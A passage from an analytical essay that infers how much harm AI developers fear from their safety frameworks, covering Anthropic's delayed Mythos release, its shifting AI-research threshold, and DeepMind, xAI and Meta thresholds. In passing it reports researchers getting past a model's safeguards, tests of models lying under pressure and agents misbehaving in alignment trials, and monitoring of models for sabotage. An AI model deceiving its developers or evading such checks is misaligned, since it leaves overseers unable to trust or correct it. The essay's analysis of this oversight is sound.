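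Some outside evidence supports the claim about the lead. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after February, and Mythos-level abilities had been on general sale for less than half of that time. But most customers buy Claude for other work, so a rival model's hacking ability is a poor measure of the commercial lead.

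The table doesn't include the value of any lead Anthropic lost by delaying, which could be large. Investors valued Anthropic at about $965 billion in late May, and losing 0.1% of that would cost nearly $1 billion. But they agreed to that valuation while Mythos was still restricted, so they can't have thought the delay was doing serious damage.

Anthropic's conduct is better evidence of the delay's cost than Amodei's statement. In the month before the launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number working on the safeguards. To release sooner, it also accepted classifiers that it considered too broad. If waiting had cost Anthropic nothing, or if the company had been enjoying the attention, it would have had little reason to do either. This suggests that the delay had a real cost by May, but doesn't show how large it was.

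### Other reasons to wait

Early access helped defenders, and Anthropic gave this as a reason from the start. Its first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. If Anthropic valued the defenders' head start for its own sake, the lower bound applies to the sum of the harm avoided and the benefit to defenders, and the harm alone could be below it. The 150 organisations that joined on 2 June had a head start of one week, which counts against this as the main motive, although they kept an advantage afterwards because Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. According to Anthropic, the bottleneck by early June was checking and fixing flaws. It would help to know how many of the flaws had fixes by 9 June, and whether Anthropic ever made the release date depend on that number.

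A less flattering explanation for the delay is that the model cost too much to run. MediaPost reported that a draft announcement leaked in March described it as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. Anthropic charged two and a half times as much for Mythos Preview as it charged for Fable 5 in June. If the model was too expensive for most customers in April, Anthropic gave up little revenue by waiting, and the lower bound on harm falls towards zero. Anthropic's internal figures for the cost of running each version and for how busy its chips were would largely settle whether cost explains the delay.

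The restriction was also good publicity. Fortune (2026) asked in April what the limited release would mean for Anthropic's standing and its rumoured stock market listing. The company's annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at that time to $47 billion by the start of June. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributed part of this growth to Mythos, although only the Glasswing partners could use it. If a reputation for having the most dangerous model increased sales of Anthropic's other models enough, the delay paid for itself and implies no minimum harm. However, the April announcement alone would have brought most of that attention, and nine more weeks of restriction probably added little. Sales records showing why new customers signed up after 7 April would test this directly.

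If government officials would have blocked a general release in April, Anthropic gave up nothing by not attempting one. It was already discussing the model's cyber abilities with them when it announced Glasswing, and Fable 5 came out a week after an executive order on AI and security that Anthropic had worked on with the government. The government was willing to intervene. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that three days after the release, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone.

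The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. If officials had controlled the timing all along, they would presumably have objected before 9 June, which makes a hidden veto a less convincing explanation for the delay. Letters or meeting notes from before 7 April would show whether anyone asked Anthropic to wait.

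The suspension was also nearly an experiment on the cost of withholding the model. Fable 5 was on sale for three days, unavailable for 19, and then on sale again. Daily revenue for June and July would show how much of Anthropic's income depended on Fable 5, and whether customers who lost access bought Opus 4.8 instead, waited, or left, but the filings give only quarterly totals.

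## Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic had no published threshold for cyberattacks when it held Mythos back, but it has had one for AI that automates AI research since October 2024. It has changed that threshold four times, and in November 2026 it told investors that it had met the threshold.

The danger in this case is that once models can do the work of AI researchers, each generation may help build the next one sooner, and new abilities may arrive faster than anyone can test or guard against them.

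### From a junior researcher to the whole research staff

Under version 2.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 15 October 2024, a model crossed the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic or if it caused "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as two years of progress, at the average 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

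Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, the factor by which one would have to multiply an older model's training compute to match a newer model's performance. It estimated that actual computing power had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms contributed another 2.8-fold, and that improvements made after training contributed another 3-fold. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold growth a year, or roughly 1,200-fold over two years, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

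Anthropic also applied the rule-out standard it had used for Claude Opus 4 to this threshold. A model was safely below the threshold if it couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

Anthropic split the threshold into two levels in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. The junior-researcher test became AI R&D-4, and the acceleration test became AI R&D-5. The definitions stayed the same, but AI R&D-5 now required at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop government-backed thieves. Version 2.0 had required only ASL-3, though Anthropic had said it expected to need more. AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had found and reduced the risks from models pursuing their own goals.

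On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the junior-researcher test, but wrote that ruling this out was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which did much of what the R&D-4 written case would have done, and it already had ASL-3 security. Designating the model would therefore have added little burden, and not designating it gave up little protection. When H and L are both close to zero, their ratio could be almost anything, so the decision not to designate the model is not useful evidence about K.

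Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect two weeks later, on 24 February, no longer included the test. It describes AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The threshold would apply once Anthropic determined that a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

The burden of proof also changed. Anthropic previously had to show that a model was unlikely to have reached the threshold, but now it had to determine that a model had reached it. If "unlikely" means about 20% and "determine" means more likely than not, the probability cutoff rose from 20% to at least 50%, and K fell from 4 to at most 1.

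A more charitable reading is that Anthropic moved the precaution to another part of the policy. Version 3.0 has a separate threshold for sabotage by AI systems that a company relies on heavily, which applies as soon as catastrophic sabotage is "plausible". That is a lower bar than automating a junior researcher's whole job, and it covers the risk addressed by the written case for R&D-4. Anthropic did not carry over the promise of ASL-4 security, however. It now recommends comparable security for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone.

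### Doubling the pace of progress

Readers then pointed out that "two years of progress in one" could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or merely doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), effective 2 April, specifies the pace of progress and sets out the two tests that still apply. Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at up to five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI.

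Doubling the pace is demanding because it means fitting two normal years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows 3-fold in a normal year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for 9-fold effective scaling. Doubling that pace would require 9 × 9, or 81-fold, effective scaling in one year.

If AI doubled the rate of algorithmic progress but had no effect on the supply of chips, algorithms would improve 9-fold in a year instead of 3-fold. Total scaling would be 3 × 9, or 27-fold, which is only one and a half times the normal pace. To reach 81-fold with the same growth in chips, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. A company could therefore make its researchers twice as productive and still be well short of the threshold.

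Version 3.1 compared the pace with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4, effective 8 July, added a comparison with the fastest pace Anthropic had seen over at least three generations of models without such help. The pace must now be double both. The table assumes that the fastest earlier pace was 9-fold a year.

| Pace without AI's help | Actual pace | Doubling under version 3.1? | Doubling under version 3.4? |
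|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 81-fold | Yes | Yes |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | Yes | No |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | Yes | No |

Anthropic wanted to exclude the case in the bottom row, where progress from other sources has slowed, AI has made up the difference, and the overall pace is unchanged. Its reason is that these two effects could keep cancelling out, so there could be a strong argument for expecting steady progress rather than an explosion. Anthropic wrote that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI, and that this has been hard to turn into a workable test.

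That is reasonable if the worry is how fast the outside world has to adapt, but it's less convincing as a reason to delay safeguards. In the bottom row AI already accounts for half of progress, and if the slowdown came from a temporary shortage of chips, the pace could jump when the shortage ended. A company using version 3.4 might then recognise that the threshold had been met only after the jump had begun.

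Version 3.4 also changed a word that acts as a probability cutoff. Version 3.1 required only that continuing the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, while version 3.4 requires that this seem "likely". If "could" means 20% and "likely" means 60%, the K implied by that condition alone falls from 4 to 0.67.

| Revision | What moved | Effect on designation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Costs, and so perhaps the ratio | No harder to meet, but costlier at the upper level |
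| 3.0 (February 2026) | Definition, and apparently the ratio | Much harder |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Definition | Easier if other sources of progress slow down, harder for anyone who had read version 3.0 as being about productivity |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Definition, and the cutoff for one condition | Harder |

Anthropic called the changes in version 3.1 mostly clarifications but acknowledged that some were substantive. It did not change this threshold in versions 3.2 and 3.3. Version 3.4 seems to have still been in force in mid-November, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found nothing on Anthropic's policy page newer than an August risk report.

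### The determination of November 2026

None of these revisions reflects a change in what Anthropic believed about its models. Its beliefs changed in the autumn, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives the background. According to Zinner, Anthropic reported there that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than 2x. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025, but it thought AI had been a key reason the faster trends continued.

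METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unredacted version and thought the public one understated the acceleration. It calculated from Anthropic's private figures that the factor was 1.97. With the 9-fold baseline from Anthropic's example, that would mean about 76-fold scaling in a year, slightly below the 81-fold needed to cross the threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

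Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, stated that the company had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. A week later, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) stated that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had determined that it met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models.

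The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The acceleration test concerns the pace of progress across models, and it allows Anthropic to act on an expectation of faster progress. This is sensible because by the time a faster trend appears in benchmark scores, the research that produced it is already finished.

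It also makes the belief very hard to check. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other things.

We can still estimate a rough range for K. Suppose Anthropic put the probability that it met the threshold at 20% to 45% in August, when it held back, and at 50% to 80% in November. The August decision then implies an upper bound on K of between 1.2 and 4, and the November decision implies a lower bound of between 0.25 and 1. A range of 0.25 to 4 covers all of these cases. The probabilities are guesses, but a more serious weakness is that Anthropic faced different costs on the two occasions.

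### Why a prospectus matters

The August report was voluntary in that Anthropic chose to promise such reports and decides what goes into them. A company must file a registration statement, whose main part is the prospectus, before it sells shares to the American public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the company if the statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out a material fact that they needed, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. US companies' usual legal protection for forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings.

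Silence about a threshold therefore costs the company more in a prospectus than in a safety report. Call the extra expected cost S. It falls on the company only if it has in fact met the threshold and kept quiet, so it adds to the private cost of a false negative:

private K = (H + S)/L

Suppose H and L are both $20 million for the company. K is then 1, and the company would announce that it had met the threshold once the probability that it had done so reached 50%. Now suppose it is selling $50 billion of shares, that they would fall by 10% if the omission came to light, and that there is a 4% chance of having to compensate investors in full. S is then $200 million, K rises to 11, and the cutoff drops to about 8%. These figures are invented, but they show how a company could become much more willing to announce the same fact without becoming more worried about AI.

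Whoever edited the filings seems to have had S in mind. In October, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after the acceleration had occurred. On 2 November it added that it had failed to identify one in the past. Securities lawyers worry about filings that describe something as a mere possibility when it has already happened, because this can mislead investors. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, although Anthropic had said in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it would soon publish more on acceleration.

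One complication for this explanation is that a company preparing to sell shares tends to disclose every risk it can think of. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk as it prepares for IPO* (2026) notes that one of the risks was existential risk to humanity. A generic warning in 90 pages of risks is weak evidence of what a company believes. The November determination is more informative because it is specific and because Anthropic had written the opposite about its current models two weeks earlier.

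Investors may also have welcomed the news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If so, telling investors that AI is about to double the pace of research is partly a safety disclosure and partly a sales pitch. A false positive might raise the share price for a while, which would lower L and push the private ratio up further. But overstating progress also carries legal liability, which limits what the company can claim.

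The timing of version 3.4 also gives reason to suspect that Anthropic made the test stricter to avoid an awkward designation during its share sale. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement on 1 June, and the stricter test took effect five weeks later, while the company was preparing to list. But before the sale took place, Anthropic declared that it had met the stricter test, which is hard to reconcile with that motive unless the plan failed.

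### What the determination required

Anthropic's policy lists what the company plans to do at this threshold:

- run ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, including from employees and from the models themselves
- assess its models' alignment systematically
- find jailbreaks internally better than the participants in its bug bounties do
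- publish risk reports on all of this, with outside review

Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October, five weeks before the determination, it met its goal for finding jailbreaks, at least for its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. The plan does not include a pause in training or release.

Even outside review may not follow automatically from the November determination. Anthropic requires it when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. The determination was about expected future models, and Anthropic had just written that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Read literally, the policy lets the company meet the threshold before any of its models has crossed it, and the duties that depend on a particular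 model need not apply until one does.

Because designation has such light consequences, it shows very little about how much harm Anthropic fears. A designation at probability p implies that H is at least L × (1 − p)/p. The table assumes that p was 60% and uses invented figures for both costs.

| Consequence of designation | Loss from a false positive (L) | Least H consistent with designating |
|---|---|---|
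| Extra logging, testing and reports | $20 million | $13 million |
| ASL-4 security and a halt until it is ready | $5 billion | $3.3 billion |

The lower bound on K is 0.67 in both rows because it depends only on p. But a company that designates in the top row might be worried about anything from a modest embarrassment to a catastrophe. The bottom row resembles what R&D-5 could have meant under version 2.1, when Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model without the required safeguards. A designation on those terms would have been much stronger evidence of concern.

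Light consequences do have the advantage of removing most of the reason to avoid the label. Anthropic might never have made its determination if doing so had required a halt. An outsider learns more about the company's belief when a threshold's consequences are light, and more about its cost ratio when they are heavy.

### Anthropic's defence and the pause

The history of this threshold leaves Anthropic open to criticism. Version 3.0 of its policy raised the threshold and reduced what Anthropic had to do once a model reached it, at a time when Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models met the old test. Anthropic's stated reason for no longer making such commitments alone is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. This argument about competition doesn't explain why Anthropic needed to drop the junior-researcher test.

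In an essay at the end of November, Amodei gave a broader defence of building advanced AI. He argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices its builders make, so the question is how to build AI as well as whether to. A critic could accept this and still object that a company whose business plan depends on self-improvement is badly placed to choose to go slowly.

Anthropic has also taken a more expensive step than its threshold required. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up with development. Amodei's essay presents the company's measures as voluntary.

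If the determination led to the pause, the threshold had heavier consequences in practice than on paper, and the bottom row of the table is more accurate. If the pause was instead caused by outside pressure, the coming share sale or a problem with a particular model, it is weak evidence about this threshold. A pause on releases also leaves Anthropic free to use its newest models for its own research, and the danger of automated AI research begins with that internal use. It would help to know whether Anthropic has slowed this use, and what evidence about the pace of progress would lead it to resume releases.

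## Numerical and alert thresholds at Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly describe dangerous abilities in words and then judge whether a model has them. Google DeepMind adds an early-warning line below its main thresholds. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has published limits on test scores. Meta starts from the catastrophes it wants to prevent and works back to the models that could contribute to them. For the most part, the early-warning line and the numerical limits don't make K easier to infer.

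### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the critical level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment.

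After an alert, DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level and writes a response plan, which usually involves safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead include moving the alert threshold. Moving it makes sense when a test has become too easy, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether DeepMind did so for that reason or to avoid an inconvenient alert. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, considers the current version an improvement but objects that DeepMind still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

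According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, and DeepMind kept its existing safeguards running. Google DeepMind's July 2026 model card, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, says that DeepMind did extra cyber testing on the new model because earlier models had triggered the alert. DeepMind found the model below the critical level and strengthened its safeguards against cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

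In the other domains, DeepMind relied on its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro because it judged that Gemini 3.6 Flash was not materially more capable in any area the framework covers. Yet Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% on a benchmark of machine-learning engineering, compared with 42.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepMind may still be right, since its thresholds for AI research concern real acceleration of its own work and full automation of research teams. The comparison shows that, in practice, an alert makes DeepMind retest a model when it might otherwise have reused an older result.

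In April 2026, DeepMind published version 3.1 of the framework, updating the September 2025 version. It combined misalignment with AI research in one risk domain, recommended stronger security for models that reach the critical levels for misuse, and added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover harm that is significant but less than severe. A tracked level does not necessarily have a lower K than a critical one, and the same is true of OpenAI's High and Critical levels.

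### What the gap between the lines implies

DeepMind's two lines correspond to two decisions: when to start further testing, and when to apply full safeguards. Let t be the cost of further testing, and suppose that the tests would settle whether the model has the capability. Doing nothing costs pH on average, and applying full safeguards straight away costs (1 − p)L. Testing is the cheapest choice when p is between

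t/H and 1 − t/L.

Call the lower value the alert probability, a, and the upper value the safeguard probability, s. Then t = aH and t = (1 − s)L, so

K = H/L = (1 − s)/a.

If testing costs so much that the two lines meet, this becomes the original formula, K = (1 − p*)/p*.

| Alert probability (a) | Safeguard probability (s) | Cost of testing as a share of L | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 50% | 25 |
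| 2% | 90% | 10% | 5 |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 1 |

A wide gap means that testing costs little compared with full safeguards, so a low alert threshold alone does not show that a developer is cautious. The developers in the top two rows both start testing at 2%, but one has a K five times as high as the other's. The one in the second row tests early mainly because testing costs it so little.

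DeepMind publishes neither probability. Its thresholds are also levels of capability, and part of the gap between them allows for progress between assessments. If DeepMind tested models twice as often, it could narrow the gap without changing its view of the costs. The harm itself is also hard to estimate. DeepMind attempted to estimate expected harm for some weapons scenarios in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), but called the estimates highly uncertain.

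A rough bracket for K is still possible from the cyber decision on Gemini 3.6 Flash. If the extra tests cost 1% to 10% as much as full safeguards, and DeepMind put the probability of danger at 5% to 20% beforehand, choosing to test implies a lower bound on K of between 0.05 and 2. If DeepMind put that probability at between 1% and 20% after the tests, declining to designate implies an upper bound of between 4 and 99. The bracket covering all these cases runs from 0.05 to 99, which rules out almost nothing.

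DeepMind's security recommendations are more informative, because they assume that a model already has the capability in question. For cyberattacks, DeepMind recommends security level 2+, which is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals. It argues that the benefits of a higher level probably wouldn't justify the harm to innovation, since defenders can use AI too. It recommends level 3 for AI that substantially accelerates AI development and level 4 for AI that can replace whole research teams.

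Suppose that moving from level 2+ to level 3 costs $500 million. DeepMind's recommendations imply that the move would prevent less than $500 million of expected harm from a stolen cyber model, and more than that from a stolen model that accelerates AI research. This ranks the two dangers without guessing p. However, DeepMind offers these levels as recommendations for the whole industry, and allows itself to decide that weaker security is adequate.

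### xAI's limits on test scores

In February 2025, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) left the limits for malicious use to a later version. By December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) had two numerical conditions for releasing a model:

- It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test that xAI developed with SecureBio.
- It must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

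The current version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June and contains neither number. xAI now promises to release a model only if the risks are "acceptable", with a margin of safety. It also plans to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the framework gives no figures for either. Those estimates would be close to what an outsider would need to calculate K. xAI still refers to thresholds and risk tiers, so it may have kept numerical limits and stopped publishing them.

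xAI applied both limits to models with safeguards in place, so they concerned residual risk. Neither was a cutoff probability, so outsiders lose less than it seems.

If a model passes after answering 4% of restricted questions, the danger depends on how many malicious users ask such questions and how much each answer helps them. The table's figures apply if malicious users get the same 4% answer rate and the disaster would do $200 billion of damage.

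| Malicious requests a year | Chance that one answer leads to a disaster | Requests answered | Chance of a disaster in a year | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4 | 0.0004% | $0.8 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 400 | 0.04% | $80 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% | $80 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 400 | 4% | $8 billion |

The expected damage varies by a factor of 10,000, but the score is the same in every row. The limit can also rank models in the wrong order. If the model in the top row answered 6% of restricted questions, it would fail even though its expected damage would be only $1.2 million, while the model in the bottom row would still pass.

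If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of getting an answer, someone who tries 17 phrasings of a question has a 50% chance of getting at least one answer, and someone who tries 50 has an 87% chance. But the attempts may not be independent. A model might always answer the same 4% of questions and refuse the rest however often people ask. The risk would then depend heavily on whether those questions were harmless textbook material or the hardest steps in making a weapon.

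The honesty limit has an even weaker connection to catastrophe. It was already in the August version of xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), and *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong forum post, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. A model may be harmless even if it lies about small things under pressure. A model that is honest in 99% of tests could still deceive its developer when it matters most.

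So K can't be derived from either limit. To infer even the ratio for a single request, an outsider would need to know what xAI gave up to reach 1 in 20. xAI's internal test included both harmless and restricted questions, but the framework didn't limit how many of the harmless ones a model could refuse.

xAI's treatment of cyberattacks comes closer to a designation. In December, it relied on its basic policy of refusing clearly criminal requests, because outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional. In June, it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help, and described additional refusal training, filters and monitoring. If xAI put the danger at 5% to 20% in December and 80% to 95% in June, these decisions imply an upper bound on K of between 4 and 19 and a lower bound of between 0.05 and 0.25. The bracket from 0.05 to 19 depends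 entirely on those guesses, and it assumes that the costs did not change in six months.

### How "uniquely" changes Meta's threshold

Meta's framework starts with catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of biological weapons to people with little skill, and describes scenarios that could lead to them. Its risk levels depend on how much a model would contribute to those scenarios. In Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025), a model reached the highest level, Critical, if it would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios and Meta could not reduce the risk. A model was rated High if it gave significant help but did not make the scenario possible.

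The main test in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced this version in April 2026, is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario. Meta defines a substantial contribution as a material factor in the outcome, and a uniquely enabling model as an "essential controlling factor". A model that saves an attacker months of work could be a material factor even if the attacker could have succeeded without it.

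The word "uniquely" raises the threshold for designating a model if only some materially helpful models are also essential. Suppose a developer designates a model when it thinks there is a 10% chance that the model uniquely enables a catastrophe. If u is the share of materially helpful models that are also essential, the chance that a model is essential is u times the chance that it is materially helpful. The developer therefore designates the model only when the chance of material help reaches 10%/u.

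| Share of helpful models that are essential (u) | Cutoff for material help | K inferred from that cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 20% | 4 |
| 20% | 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 100% | 0 |

In the bottom row, even certainty that a model would materially help an attacker isn't enough. The developer's K for essential models is 9 throughout, but an outsider worried about materially helpful models will conclude that the developer hardly cares about missing one. Part of this difference may be justified, because an attacker with good alternatives gains less from the model, so H is smaller.

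Meta also changed what it compares a model with. In 2025, an outcome counted only if nobody could achieve it with existing tools and resources, which could include other companies' AI. The 2026 version excludes general-purpose AI from the comparison, so an outcome can still count even if a rival's general-purpose model already makes it possible.

Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), called the new framework "more rigorous". That is a fair description of the definition, which covers more models. But Meta also changed the instruction for Critical models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for High models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The practical change is smaller than these labels suggest, because the old framework already let Meta proceed once safeguards had reduced the risk. Still, a designation sounds less drastic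 than before, and if it does cost Meta less, Meta could designate more models without being more worried about any of them.

### Meta's decision on Muse Spark 1.1

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026 through its Meta AI assistant and an API for outside developers. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) rates the model High in chemistry and biology before safeguards, as Meta had rated its predecessor. Meta could not rule out a High rating in cybersecurity, which it presents as the main change from version 1.0. It concluded that safeguards reduced the risk in both areas to "moderate or lower".

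Meta's cyber tests have two stages, somewhat like DeepMind's two lines. A model is rated moderate or lower if it solves less than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge. Allowing ten attempts makes the test stricter than it sounds, because if all the challenges were equally hard, a model would need only a 13% chance of success on each attempt to reach 75%. A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally High, and Meta will not deploy it until it has completed harder tests. Meta therefore bears the delay while the model's risk is uncertain, whereas a DeepMind alert does not in itself hold up a release.

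Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of one set of hacking challenges on single attempts. But it succeeded on only 0.8% and 0.5% of two much harder sets, compared with 14.8% and 26.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Treating it as High on this evidence looks cautious, though even a very low success rate could be enough, because Meta's examples of High performance include a single undetected attack on a realistic network.

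Meta writes in one place that it could not rule out High, and in another that the model had "demonstrated capabilities" at that level. If "cannot rule out" means 37% or less, K is at least 1.7. If Meta was 90% sure, K is at least 0.11. Version 1.0 provides an upper bound, because Meta apparently did not rate it High in cybersecurity. If Meta thought there was a 10% chance that version 1.0 was High, K is at most 9. If it thought the chance was 1%, K is at most 99. The widest range is 0.11 to 99. Even this range assumes that a mistake would have been equally bad for both versions, although version 1.1 was more exposed to misuse because developers could connect it to their own tools.

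Meta's report also contains what xAI's framework lacked: rates for both kinds of error on single requests. On a test of cyber misuse in conversation, attackers got harmful answers from Muse Spark 1.1 in 2.8% of attempts, and the model wrongly refused 5.7% of harmless requests. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 39.1% and 1.3%. If Meta could have chosen GPT-5.5's balance, it accepted 4.4 percentage points more false refusals to prevent 36.3 points of misuse. With b as the share of real requests that are malicious, that choice implies

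K for a single request ≥ (4.4/36.3) × (1 − b)/b.

| Share of requests that are malicious (b) | Least K for a single request |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 121 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,212 |

This ratio compares one harmful answer with one needless refusal, so it can't replace K in the decision to designate a model. Meta also ran the tests itself, and may simply lose little business when its assistant refuses a question about hacking. But the calculation shows that readers can learn more about a developer's priorities from two published error rates than from a limit on one of them.

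Meta also has score limits, which it offers as examples and may revise. On BioTIER, a test of requests that could help someone develop biological weapons, at least 80% of a model's responses must be safe, or 40% under typical attacks. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 97.7% without the attacks. The 20% of unsafe responses that Meta allows without attacks isn't comparable to xAI's limit of 1 in 20, because the questions differ.

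Another limit allows a model to misbehave in up to 50% of trials on a test of AI agents' alignment. Meta announced it on the same day as the safety report for Muse Spark 1.0, which misbehaved in 47.7% of trials. Meta may have chosen the limit so that the model would pass, though 50% is also an obvious round number. Records showing whether Meta had seen the score when it chose the limit would settle the question. Version 1.1 misbehaved in 1.1% of trials, so the limit no longer constrains Meta's models.

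### Releasing the weights

If Meta finds that Muse Spark 1.1 is more dangerous than it thought, it can tighten the filters, ban users or switch off the API. It can do none of this for a model whose weights it has published, because anyone can keep a copy. DeepMind's framework notes that releasing the weights may also let people remove the safeguards. Publishing the weights therefore raises H, because the safeguards prevent less harm and the harm lasts longer.

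Suppose a dangerous model does $50 million of expected damage a month. If the developer offers the model through an API, it finds and fixes the problem after three months, so H is $150 million. If it publishes the weights, the damage continues for 36 months, until better models make this one obsolete, and H is $1.8 billion. Let L, the benefit lost by withholding a harmless model, be $150 million in both cases. K is then 1 for API access and 12 for published weights, so the cutoff falls from 50% to 7.7%.

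Waiting to publish the weights is also more valuable because a developer can't take them back once they are published. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and waiting six months would cost $30 million and show whether it is.

| Choice | Expected cost, API access | Expected cost, open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $7.5 million | $90 million |
| Wait six months | $30 million | $30 million |
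| Never release | $142.5 million | $142.5 million |

The 5% chance is below the cutoff in both cases, so a developer choosing only between releasing now and never releasing would publish the weights. If it can also wait, it should offer API access immediately and hold the weights back.

In 2025, Meta wrote that it intended to keep releasing models openly. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, read the framework as mostly meaning that Meta would not publish the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities. The 2026 version still allows open releases but requires harder tests for them. Meta must train the model further in dangerous subjects to find the upper limit of its abilities, and assume that attackers can retrain it.

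Keeping weights private is weak evidence of a high K, because a company that wants to sell access to its model has a commercial reason to withhold them. If Meta would lose more in API sales by publishing the weights than it would gain from goodwill and outside improvements, it would keep them private however low the probability of danger. Withholding the weights of a model it had no plans to sell would be stronger evidence.

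DeepMind keeps its Gemini models closed but publishes the weights of a smaller family, Gemma. Its framework lets it accept weaker security for a model at a critical level if the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. In the example above, publishing the weights passes that test when the alternative is never releasing them, since $90 million is less than $142.5 million. But a developer that compared only these two options would miss the $60 million it could save by waiting.

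## Clauses that tie safeguards to what competitors do

Safeguards on a dangerous model are worth less once another developer has released a similar model without them, because an attacker can use that one instead. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks therefore let each company consider marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds to what rivals' models already pose, and so go without a safeguard it would otherwise think necessary.

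### What the two policies allow

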